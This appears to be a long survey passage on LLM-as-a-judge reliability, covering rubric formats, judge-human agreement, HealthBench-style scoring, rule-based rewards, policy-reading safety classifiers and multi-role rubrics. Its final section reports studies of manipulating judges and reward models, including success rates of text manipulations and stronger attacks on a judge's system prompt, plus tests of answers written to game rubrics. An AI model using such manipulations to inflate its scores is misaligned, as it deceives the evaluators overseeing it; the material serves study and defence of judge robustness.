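A judge that applied a rubric perfectly would give the same score whether the description of a 5 came first or last. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with five judges at temperature zero. They listed the levels from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or kept the usual order and replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. The table shows the share of scores on BiGGen Bench that differed from those under the usual rubric:

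| Judge | From 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 23% | 18% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 31% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3 32B | 29% | 26% | 25% | 29% |
| Mistral Small | 31% | 28% | 25% | 22% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46% | 35% | 31% | 33% |

The scores that changed moved by only 1.1 to 1.2 points on average. The experiment did not include a second run of the usual prompt as a baseline, so ordinary variation between runs may account for part of these figures.

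The changes also had little effect on accuracy. No judge's rank correlation with the human scores on BiGGen Bench changed by more than 0.032. Li and colleagues recommend trying unusual formats, such as listing the highest score first, but a format that helped one judge often hurt another. For example, Roman numerals slightly raised GPT-4o's correlation with the human scores and lowered Qwen3 32B's.

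Adding a reference answer worth 5 points changed 35% to 46% of the scores and generally brought them closer to human scores, so a high rate of change is not a fault in itself. Adding one worth 1 to 4 points was riskier, because several judges then gave too many answers the same score as the reference.

A judge's verdict on one criterion can also depend on which other criteria it assesses at the same time. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this effect rubric interference. It is another reason to use a separate call for each criterion when the cost allows it.

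### Clarifying the clauses that judges dispute

When several judges disagree about an answer, the cause may be an unclear rubric. Han and Kim tested whether designers can find and repair the unclear parts without collecting any human labels. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Claude Opus 5.5, acting as editor, split each rubric into separate clauses.
2. Five judges applied every clause to a small set of practice items, and the researchers measured how often pairs of judges disagreed on each clause.
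3. The editor rewrote the most disputed clauses after seeing the items that had split the judges and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it added examples that all five judges had passed or failed.

The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They graded news summaries from SummEval, medical replies from HealthBench and conversational replies from USR Topical-Chat, all of which already had human labels. The experiment took 129,770 requests to the judges.

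Agreement might improve for reasons other than clearer wording, since almost any edit that adds examples or context can raise it. As a control, the editor followed the same instructions to rewrite an equal number of clauses chosen at random from those it had not selected. If both versions raised agreement equally, identifying the disputed clauses would have made no difference.

The experiment was preregistered, meaning that Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses, measures and tests before collecting the results. They recorded the plan in their own version-control system rather than an outside registry. They decided to count a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The table shows all nine planned comparisons:

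| Dataset | Alpha between judges, compared with the original rubric | Alpha between judges, compared with the random-clause control | Agreement with people, compared with the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

The last column shows Kendall's tau for SummEval, a rank correlation for USR, and for HealthBench an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. After correction for nine comparisons, only the two gains in alpha on SummEval were statistically significant.

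On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses made the judges agree more with one another, and rewriting other clauses did not. The judges showed no clear gain in agreement with the experts, but a small gain is possible, since the confidence interval for that comparison runs from −0.037 to 0.021.

Suppose, for example, that a rubric asks whether a summary "covers the important points". Some judges take this to mean all of them and others most of them. If the editor changes the clause to say "all", the judges will agree more. But if the experts meant "most", every judge now applies the wrong standard. The judges' disagreement shows that the clause is ambiguous, but not which meaning the experts intended.

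In all three datasets, the judges agreed slightly less with people after the editor rewrote disputed clauses than after it rewrote randomly chosen ones. The differences were between 0.007 and 0.022, and each could be due to chance.

The null results on the other two datasets are weak evidence that the method fails there. On HealthBench, the editor changed only five of the 34 criteria, and these applied to 15% of the test items. If the overall effect was proportional to the share of items affected, alpha on those items would have had to rise by about 0.33 to raise overall alpha by 0.05. There were also no suitable examples to add to any of the five criteria. On USR, the judges already agreed fairly well, so there was less room for improvement.

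Agreement between judges improved, but not every judge became more consistent across repeated runs. On SummEval, the share of repeated runs that gave different scores rose from 8.6% to 11.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 6.2% to 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, while the other three judges became more consistent.

Letting a model revise a whole rubric without human labels can do much more harm. When Asgari and colleagues had Claude review the researcher's security checks, it added requirements such as advice on fixing each weakness, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Another rubric had gained a check for omitted weaknesses after a model saw human labels. Claude deleted that check as too vague, and the rubric then caught only 8% to 25% of unexpected omissions, down from 100%.

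Asgari and colleagues trace such damage by dividing responsibility for each failed report equally among the checks it failed. Each check's share counts in its favor if the report was flawed and against it if the report was correct. The calculation needs only one human label per report, pass or fail. Of 186 checks that the reviewing models deleted, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only two had helped to fail a correct report.

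### When judges agree with one another but not with people

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared agreement between judges with agreement between people. Five judges and three people scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between the scores of two judges, two people, or a judge and a person:

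| Quality | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Invented information | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Whether the answer does what the task requires | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two qualities, judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the agreement among people. The judges seem to share a standard that the people didn't use. On the third quality, which has verifiable requirements, the figure was 88%. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference to subjectivity. Their evidence is limited because they studied only one objective quality, and invented information can arguably be checked too.

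Averaging the scores of a panel of judges reduces random errors but doesn't change the standard the judges share. Mukherjee and colleagues report correlations as angles, which are converted back here. For acceptable language, the average score of all five judges has a correlation of about 0.38 with the average of two people, compared with 0.25 for a single judge and 0.43 for a third person. They estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would never raise the correlation to the third person's level. For invented information, the five-judge panel came close to that level, at about 0.41 against 0.44.

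Panels are also often wrong. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) found that the majority vote of panels of 5 to 17 judges was wrong on 19% to 37% of items across five benchmarks. Similarly, Corsi and colleagues' three models shared most of their errors on university essays.

The same gap can exist within a single judge. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judges score 300 answers three times each, using the same rubric:

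| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score out of 100 all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average of nine people | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average score compared with people's | 23.0 points too high | 9.5 points too high |

Llama was the more consistent but less accurate judge. Human disagreement can't explain the low correlations, since the nine people's scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another, which is unusually high for open-ended work. But all the answers came from a tiny version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, so the test is unlike most of what judges grade today.

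Judges can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other when an answer is easier to verify. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles from many cultures, judges deciding whether answers were correct reached a kappa of about 0.8 with people, close to the agreement between people. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges' agreement with experts was 0.77 to 0.84 on three kinds of scores, within the range for pairs of experts.

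### Disagreement among people as a limit

No judge can perfectly match people who disagree with each other. Suppose each person's rating combines a shared view of quality with random noise, and two people's ratings have a correlation of r. A judge that captured the shared view perfectly would have a correlation of √r with either person. Its correlation with the average of k people would be:

√[k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)]

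In the first two rows of Mukherjee and colleagues' table, the correlation between two people is r = 0.36. At that level, a perfect judge could reach a correlation of at most 0.60 with one person and 0.79 with the average of three. These limits are well above 0.36 because a perfect judge adds no noise of its own, so a judge that only matches human agreement may still have much room to improve.

The formula also shows why a judge can seem to outperform people. Researchers often compare a judge with the average of several people's ratings, which is less noisy than one person's rating, but compare people with one another individually. On the third quality in that table, the judges' correlation was 0.42 with individual people and 0.52 with the average of three. The correlation between individual people was 0.47, so the judges appear to outperform people only when compared with the average.

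*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrected this mistake in three existing studies of software work. In one, six people rated from 0 to 4 how well 400 commit messages (the notes that accompany code changes) explained the reason for each change. All six gave the same rating to only 21% of the messages, and on half of the messages their ratings differed by at least two points.

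GPT-4 agreed with the median human rating slightly less than individual people did. Its Krippendorff's alpha with the median of six people's ratings was 0.75. When He et al. left out one person at a time and compared that person with the median of the other five, alpha was 0.78. Alpha among the six people was lower, at 0.69, but it measures their agreement with each other rather than with a median.

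Choosing test items because the human raters disagreed on them also skews the comparison in the judge's favor. Those raters are certain to have low agreement on such items, so almost any outsider will seem better. GPT-4 Turbo appeared to beat the human raters on disputed summaries of computer code. But when He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place and used only the other two raters to select the disputed items, that person appeared to beat the two raters by even more than GPT-4 Turbo did.

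But human disagreement doesn't explain all of a judge's shortfall. On code summaries where all three raters gave the same score for content, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 reached an alpha of only 0.52 to 0.68. Another person wouldn't have matched those scores perfectly either, because raters sometimes agree by chance. When a check on the commit messages accounted for this, a human rater held out from the group reached 0.76 to 0.93, and GPT-4 still did significantly worse.

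The newer models did not consistently improve on the older judges. When judging the reasons given in commit messages, they had an alpha of 0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4. The comparison favors GPT-4 because the newer models used a prompt that the original researchers had chosen for working best with GPT-4.

People may disagree more about how to score individual criteria than about how to combine the scores. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* examined 2,707 comparisons in which people had scored two answers on separate criteria and also picked an overall winner. A fixed formula contradicted a person's choice 0.6% of the time when it used that person's own scores, and 28.8% of the time when it used the average scores of other people.

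### Testing a new judge

An easy first test of whether a judge follows its criteria is to have it grade the same answer against a criterion and its reverse. The two versions should be strict opposites. For an answer about spacing doses, they could be "tells the person to wait at least four hours" and "does not tell the person to wait at least four hours". A judge may fail this test because it misreads the negative, so the designer should also test it with the original criterion and an edited answer in which only the wrong gap between doses has been corrected. It helps to record separately when the judge passes both versions of the criterion, which suggests its threshold is too low, and when it fails both, which suggests its threshold is too high.

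A designer who uses human labels to revise a rubric should test it on different labels, because the rubric may fit only the first set. Several people should rate each item, and the designer should keep their individual ratings. The designer can then compare the judge and one of the raters with the same remaining raters. With 200 items and 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, so a designer with fewer items can detect only large problems.

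If human labels are scarce, disagreement between judges shows which answers to label. In *CulturalRiddles*, people disagreed about 27% of the answers on which two judges disagreed, 8.4 times the rate for the other answers. Han and Kim suggest using the judges to find ambiguous clauses and a small set of human labels to decide what those clauses should mean.

Any test that reorders or rewords a rubric also needs repeated runs of the unchanged prompt as a baseline. Uncertainty within a panel can help identify risky verdicts. Ba and colleagues combined a panel's uncertainty, mismatches between its members and, where available, their sensitivity to prompt changes into a risk score that needs no human labels. On MMLU questions, the panel was wrong 23% of the time overall but only 6% on the half with the lowest risk scores. On LLMBar, which has deliberately misleading answers, it was still wrong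 on 24% of the items with the lowest risk scores.

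## Published systems that use roles, written policies and scoring rules

Experiments on prompts usually change one part at a time, but developers of working graders have to settle the whole design, including which decisions to leave to the model, which to make in code, and whether to include a role in the prompt.

### Points and penalties in HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, the set of medical conversations that several studies above borrowed, in May 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of clinical cases, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and meeting a negative one costs points. The judge decides only whether an answer meets each criterion. Code then computes the score:

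score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points)

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a doctor asks about a patient with hemophilia. The patient is still bleeding into a joint after treatment, and their blood pressure is falling. The answer recommends fluids and more clotting factor but gives no dose and doesn't tell the doctor to call for help.

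| Criterion | Points | Met? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |

The contributions add up to −3 and the positive points to 25, so the score is −3/25, or −0.12. Ravichandran and colleagues raise negative scores to 0. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same formula without that step. An answer at −0.12 and another at 0.80 average 0.40 with the step and 0.34 without it.

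In this rubric, leaving out the call for help lowers the score by 20 points, because the answer misses the reward and also incurs the penalty. An answer with the fluids and the dose but no call for help would score 5/25, or 0.20. An answer can still score well despite the penalty if it earns enough points elsewhere. If the rubric offered 50 more points for other useful content, an answer that earned all of them but left out the call for help would score 55/75, or 0.73.

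The penalty's negative wording is also risky. The judge has to mark "fails to direct the user" as met when the answer is bad, and wording of this kind has misled even recent judges. One such mistake moves the score by 0.40. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which uses HealthBench's formula to grade summaries of clinical evidence, has a check that this criterion would fail. It sends the judge each criterion with an empty answer and requires every one to come back as not met, but an empty answer does fail to direct anyone to emergency help. A penalty for something the answer does, such as advising the doctor to wait, would pass the check, but it would no longer penalize an answer that leaves out emergency help.

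*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports how well judges apply HealthBench's criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached an F1 score of 0.62 against physicians' labels on 34 widely used criteria. The average physician reached 0.65, and OpenAI had reported 0.71 for GPT-4.1. These figures concern single criteria, so they don't show whether adding up the points works better than an overall judgment. The comparison also doesn't vary the judge's role.

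HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 successor to HealthBench, uses conversations with real clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, runs it with GPT-5.4 as the judge and adjusts the scores for length. The adjustment makes sense because a longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria. *InclusionMed* left out the original HealthBench because it no longer separated models well, meaning that the scores of eight models of very different strength had a standard deviation of 4 points or less out of 100.

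A stricter scoring rule can widen the gap between models. *ClinConsensus* describes HealthBench's scoring as compensatory, meaning that strengths make up for weaknesses, and contrasts it with conjunctive scoring, which requires an answer to meet several requirements at once. PhysicianBench, another test in *InclusionMed*, passes a case only if the model passes every checkpoint. *InclusionMed* reports that GPT-6 Astra failed about 13% of the checkpoints and Claude Fable 5.1 about 9%, a gap of about 4 percentage points, but they failed 54% and 38% of the cases, a gap of 16 points.

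### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI had combined a model's yes-or-no answers by formula before HealthBench, in order to train chatbots to refuse unsafe requests properly. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, explain that human raters with vague instructions had filled the gaps with their own assumptions. Some preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries. The researchers replaced this part of the human feedback with a procedure:

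1. A written policy assigns each request a type of response: a brief refusal, an empathetic refusal or a helpful answer.
2. A grader model estimates the probability that each of a set of statements about the reply is true, such as "the reply refuses" or "the reply uses judgmental language".
3. Rules combine the statements into three classes: ideal, less good and unacceptable.
4. A linear formula weights the probabilities and adds the result to the score from an ordinary reward model.

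In a simplified version of the rules for a request that the chatbot should refuse, an ideal reply refuses, isn't judgmental and doesn't comply. A less good reply differs only in being judgmental, and any reply that complies is unacceptable. Suppose the grader gives a probability of 0.90 that a reply refuses, 0.20 that it is judgmental and 0.05 that it complies. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.684 for ideal, 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.171 for less good, and 0.05 for unacceptable. Scaled to add up to 100%, these become 75.6%, 18.9% and 5.5%.

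Physicians chose HealthBench's point values by hand, whereas Mu and colleagues fitted their weights to artificial replies whose correct order followed from the policy. They also checked the grader against 518 replies they had labeled themselves. Four grader models, from smallest to largest, averaged 44%, 68%, 75% and 94% accuracy on yes-or-no questions, so the smallest did worse than chance. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because the researchers had used the same replies to tune the grader's prompts.

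The chatbot trained with these rewards scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained with human feedback on safety and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful. The comparison tested the policy, grader, rules and weights together, so it can't show how much the fixed formula contributed, and it didn't involve a role. Mu and colleagues say that models were more accurate when answering specific questions than when rating a reply against a long policy, but they present this as an observation rather than an experiment. The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards* reports that OpenAI says it has used the method since GPT-4.

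### Safety classifiers that read a written policy

With rule-based rewards, changing the policy means training the chatbot again. A newer kind of overseer reads the policy each time it checks a message or reply. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two openly available models that work this way. The developer writes a policy, and the model reasons about whether the content violates it. The developer can change what counts as a violation by editing the policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) adds ready-made policies for products that teenagers use.

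OpenAI tested the models in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the hardest test, each prompt contained several policies, and a model got credit only if it classified the text correctly under all of them. The table also gives F1 scores on two public datasets:

| Model | Correct under every policy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
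|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal to OpenAI) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A score of 46.3% is compatible with fairly good judgment on each policy. With five policies and independent errors, for example, it would mean about 86% accuracy on each. OpenAI trained the last two models further to make the safeguard models. This training added 11 to 14 percentage points on the test with several policies but only 2.5 to 4.2 on the public datasets, so it may help most when a model has to keep several policies apart. Model size made little difference to the results.

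OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can still do better than a safeguard model reasoning from a written policy. A written policy is therefore most useful when the rules change often or labels are scarce. The safeguard models are also slow, and OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select which content its internal version checks. The safeguard models' written reasoning can include invented content that doesn't match the policy they were given, so developers can't treat it as proof that the model followed the policy. OpenAI's evaluation compares different models but doesn't test the effect of changing the policy's wording or adding a role.

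Other overseers put a role and a policy in one prompt. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that read policies, reproduces the prompt for one of them, DynaGuard. The prompt begins by calling the model a guardian, then lists numbered rules and instructs it to output "FAIL" if the content breaks any of them. That last instruction is a decision rule, but it is applied by the model instead of by code. The prompt in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) calls the model an expert in content safety evaluation, then gives it a list of categories and, optionally, a written policy. Testing either complete prompt measures only the combined effect of the role and the other instructions, not the effect of each part.

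Newer systems give the operator more control over the rule. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a classifier with a default policy of more than 80 specific risks, which the operator can narrow, expand or replace for each use. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets each request specify separately which categories count as unsafe and how confident the model must be to flag content. A children's website and a news archive could then use the same definition of violence, with the website blocking content at a confidence of 0.4 and the archive at 0.8. A designer can also compare two policies at matched thresholds.

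When an operator has many policies, the system also has to choose the right one. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) arranges policies on privacy, cybersecurity and other subjects in an editable tree. Its model first finds the policy that applies, then classifies the case under it. Across 7,033 cases, the model chose the right place in the tree 93.1% of the time and gave the right safety verdict 93.7% of the time, taking 58 milliseconds on average. If both figures cover the same cases, the model gave at least a few right verdicts after choosing the wrong policy, so accurate verdicts alone don't prove that a classifier relies on its policy.

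### A panel with different roles

Some designers use several roles at once, hoping each will notice something different. In *ChatEval* (2023), several copies of a model acted as referees with different roles and discussed an answer before grading it. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) reports that this approach improved correlation with human ratings by roughly 10% to 16% over a single judge.

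*ChatEval* also tests the roles themselves by giving every referee the same description, that of an annotator, and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. With two referees and two rounds of discussion, this panel did worse than the one with different roles and not clearly better than a single judge. Two copies of a model with the same instructions probably make many of the same mistakes, so they have little to correct in each other.

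This separates the effect of different roles from the effect of discussion, but not from the effect of different criteria. Roles can imply criteria, so the panel may simply have covered more aspects of the answer. Giving each referee a different list of criteria and no role would test that explanation.

### Several roles writing one rubric

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, use roles to write the grading criteria. For each question, a model writes a short rubric in each of five roles: a user, an expert in the subject, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. In each role, it also weights the criteria from 1 to 3. Code pools the five lists and removes exact duplicates. The model then answers yes or no to each criterion, and a fixed rule sets the score as the weighted share of yes answers.

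In one question, a user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. The rubric from a generic evaluator rewards an answer for listing all the companies, while the rubric from the five roles rewards it for saying that the request is impractical and proposing a narrower scope.

Fu and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks in which some answers are known to be better than others. With gpt-oss-120b, the method was 74.5% accurate on RewardBench-2 and 74.8% on JudgeBench, compared with 64.4% and 67.8% for a rubric from one generic evaluator. Across five models and three benchmarks, the method beat the best alternative by 3.1 to 16.4 percentage points.

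Five roles also write more criteria than one evaluator does. As a control, the researchers had the generic evaluator write a rubric five times and pooled the results in the same way. They ran this test with Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model:

| Source of the criteria | RewardBench-2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Generic evaluator, once | 40.3% | 40.9% |
| Generic evaluator, five times | 43.9% | 45.1% |
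| Educator, the best single role | 37.8% | 44.8% |
| All five roles | 51.2% | 55.1% |

Repetition accounts for about a third of the gain, and the five roles add the rest. No single role is responsible, since all five did worse alone than the generic evaluator on RewardBench-2, and two did on JudgeBench. Combining different points of view reliably improved results, even though telling a model to write criteria as an expert did not.

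The control leaves another explanation open, because the prompts contain much more than roles. The user, expert and educator prompts each list eight things to consider, such as whether the advice is out of date or would survive peer review. A generic evaluator given all of these questions might do just as well.

Ties could also explain part of the gain. JudgeBench has two answers per question, so guessing would give 50%, yet most of the rubrics in the table did worse, probably because many pairs received equal scores and a tie counted as a mistake. A longer and more varied rubric produces fewer ties even if it isn't better at recognizing quality. Ties could also help explain why accuracy fell by 5 to 15 percentage points when Fu and colleagues had a model merge overlapping criteria and remove conflicting ones. They attribute the drop to the loss of useful criteria, but a shorter list would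 also produce more ties.

The researchers then used the scores as rewards to train Qwen 2.5 3B on 2,000 questions. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations, the model's score rose from 25.6 to 32.1 with rubrics from five roles and to 28.7 with rubrics from a generic evaluator. Compared with the generic rubrics, the five-role rubrics raised the score for communication from 43.0 to 55.1 and for following instructions from 35.5 to 42.0. The results are less encouraging for medical use because accuracy fell from 25.8 to 24.3 and completeness from 19.5 to 18.7.

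Fu and colleagues also tested how easily an answer can game each kind of rubric. For each of 400 questions, GPT-4o wrote two answers, one using the generic rubric and one using the rubric from five roles. Each answer was meant to satisfy every criterion in its rubric while being as bad as possible otherwise. GPT-4o then rated the overall quality of both answers from 0 to 10. If a rubric covers most of what matters, an answer that satisfies it should be fairly good even when written to be bad. Fu and colleagues conclude that generic rubrics leave gaps that let poor answers score well.

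The test has the same confound as the accuracy results, since a longer list of criteria leaves less room for a bad answer, whoever wrote the list. The procedure also includes no check that each answer met its rubric. If GPT-4o couldn't satisfy the longer rubrics with bad answers, it may have written better ones instead. Repeating the test with the five pooled generic rubrics would show whether the roles make gaming harder.

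### Capping the score for a serious defect

Unlike HealthBench's penalties, a cap can't be outweighed by other points. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, proposes caps for a judge that rates software quality from 1 to 5. In one case, a program kept reserving memory without releasing it, which would eventually make it crash. The judge praised the tidy code and gave it 4 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1.

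Wahi's design divides the judge's work among four roles. For this program, they would work like this:

1. The examiner lists the facts without scoring them, including where the program reserves memory and that it never releases it.
2. The advocate argues for the highest score that these facts support, perhaps 4.
3. The challenger argues that the program has a critical memory leak.
4. The adjudicator checks this claim against the examiner's list. If the leak is real, robustness can't exceed 2, however good the advocate's argument is.

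Under another rule, the overall score can't exceed the score for any quality rated 3 or below, so the program would get at most 2 overall. That is still above the expert's 1 for robustness, but much closer to it than 4 is.

Wahi has not run this four-role judge, so there is no evidence yet for the roles, the caps or the combination. The closest evidence comes from attempts to improve an ordinary judge on 54 software projects. The table shows how often its scores exactly matched the reference scores in four of the six rounds:

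| Change to the prompt | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Original rubric | 25 of 54 (46.3%) |
| Caps for memory leaks | 25 of 54 (46.3%) |
| Caps for a second kind of leak | 23 of 54 (42.6%) |
| Reasons before the score instead of after it | 28 of 54 (51.9%) |

The caps didn't help, but in this experiment they were only text in the prompt, and the judge could ignore them or miss the leak. Enforcing a cap in code would stop the judge from ignoring it, but the judge could still miss the leak. Asking for reasons first gave a small improvement, three projects more than the original rubric. Each result comes from a single run, and a model tuned to match human experts supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 projects.

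Wahi's other evidence for fixed rules comes from a system that automatically rewrites prompts. A model reviews each proposed change, but fixed checks can reject a change the reviewer approved. In about 50 rounds, the checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had been approved by the reviewer and then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is a good argument for testing a change instead of trusting a model's opinion of it, but it has little bearing on caps on a judge's scores.

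Even with a cap, a model still decides whether a defect is real and whether it is critical. Caps can only lower scores, so they suit a lenient judge like Wahi's. If a judge reported defects that didn't exist, caps would turn each false alarm into a failing grade. A test of the design would compare the four roles with and without caps, and an ordinary judge with and without caps enforced by code.

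## Adversarial tests of judges and reward models

In most of the experiments so far, judges graded work whose authors weren't trying to fool them. But students, companies on leaderboards and models in training all benefit from a higher score, even one they get by adding text that sways the judge without improving the work. A role or a list of criteria might help a judge ignore such text.

### How often manipulation succeeds

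*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RobustJudge, a set of tests that applies 15 kinds of manipulation to answers on eight tasks. A small model wrote a deliberately poor answer to each item, and the researchers checked by hand that it was poor before manipulating it. The manipulations could change only this answer, not the judge's instructions or the competing answer. The 13 judges include GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and several models trained for grading, but many of the detailed results come from four general models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

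The study measures success in two ways. When the judge scores a single answer, a manipulation succeeds if the score rises by more than the answer's quality, as measured by a separate automatic metric. When the judge compares the poor answer with a good reference answer, the manipulation succeeds if the judge fails to choose the reference. On translations, the strongest manipulation succeeded 94.6% of the time in single-answer scoring and 51.1% in comparisons.

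The first measure overstates the danger because it counts any rise, however small, and can even count a fall. On code summaries, OpenChat 3.5 scored an empty answer about half a point out of 10 lower than the original poor one, yet this counted as a success every time because the automatic quality measure fell further. The second measure counts every wrong choice, including those the judge would have made anyway. Still, under the strongest manipulation these judges did no better than picking at random, which would be wrong 50% of the time.

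The rate of wrong choices also depended on the task. This table averages three manipulations and four judges:

| Task | Wrong choices |
|---|---|
| Summarizing code | 74.0% |
| Summarizing news articles | 69.6% |
| Writing code | 61.7% |
| Translating between programming languages | 44.9% |
| Translating between human languages | 35.3% |
| Logic, mathematics and factual knowledge | 28.3% to 30.9% |

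Li and colleagues suggest that judgments of summaries are easier to manipulate because they involve partly subjective qualities, while a mathematical answer is either right or wrong. Some reference summaries may also be less clearly better than the poor ones, which would raise the rate without any manipulation. The rate also varied greatly between judges, from 6.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 60.0% for Mistral 7B on mathematics.

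Alibaba's commercial judge, PAI-Judge, scores qualities such as accuracy and fluency separately, much like an analytic rubric, and also gives an overall score. It resisted the standard manipulations, which got a nearly worthless text an overall score of only 2.0. A more elaborate manipulation got the text 8.0 overall and an average of 9.5 on the separate qualities. Scoring the qualities separately gave no protection in this case because nearly all of the scores rose together.

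*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks on a judge's system prompt were considerably more effective than attacks through the submitted text. This fits Laddha and colleagues' finding that a role at odds with the task could lower a small judge's accuracy by 12 points. Designers therefore need to control who can edit a judge's role or rubric.

### Nine judge prompts and six components

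To find out what makes a prompt robust, Li and colleagues split nine published judge prompts into six components: a role, an instruction to score or compare, a request that the judge first write its own answer, evaluation criteria, a request for an explanation, and an output format.

The original version of the study gives success rates for three of the nine prompts and for a fourth that the researchers optimized. Starting from the Arena-Hard prompt, they changed one component at a time and kept the version that best resisted one manipulation. This search used only OpenChat 3.5 and translations from Chinese to English. They then tested the result on five other language pairs, three more judges and two more manipulations. The table shows what each prompt contains and the average success rate of the three manipulations on translations:

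| | Vanilla | Google Vertex | Arena-Hard | Optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Criteria | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge's own answer | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **OpenChat 3.5** | 11% | 3% | 2% | 6% |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 12% | 10% | 15% | 4% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 40% | 44% | 62% | 18% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 14% | 43% | 1% | 1% |

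The choice of prompt matters. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate of the manipulations ranged from 1% to 43% across prompts, and the rate for one manipulation ranged from 0% to 73%. But no prompt component had a consistent effect. Google Vertex and Arena-Hard, which both add criteria and a request for an explanation, did better than the vanilla prompt on OpenChat and worse on Mistral. Arena-Hard differs from Google Vertex only in asking for the judge's own answer, and its rate was much lower on Llama but higher on Mistral. A prompt that stops one manipulation may also fail against another. With Arena-Hard on Mistral, one manipulation succeeded 96% of the time and another 2%.

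The optimized prompt averaged 7% across the four judges, compared with 19% to 25% for the others. It contains the same components as Arena-Hard, including a role ("expert evaluator") and a short list of qualities to consider, so its advantage must come from how those components are worded.

The optimized prompt did worse than two existing prompts, Arena-Hard and Google Vertex, on OpenChat, the judge used in the search. The study's text reports the opposite, giving 20.08% for Arena-Hard and 23.06% for Google Vertex. However, its table gives 2.08% and 3.06%, which match the rates for the individual manipulations. The revised version still states that the optimized prompt consistently beats existing ones.

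These results can't separate the effect of a role from that of criteria. All four prompts contain a role, and every prompt with criteria also includes a request for an explanation. The search must have compared different versions of each component, but the study reports only the final prompt. The criteria are also a few named qualities, such as accuracy and relevance, so the experiment doesn't test a rubric that describes what earns each score.

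The optimized prompt asks the judge to choose between two answers, so the rates presumably count wrong choices. If so, a prompt could lower the rate by making the judge better at comparing translations, even if the judge remained just as easy to manipulate. Running each prompt on the unmanipulated answers would show how much of the difference in rates comes from ordinary accuracy.

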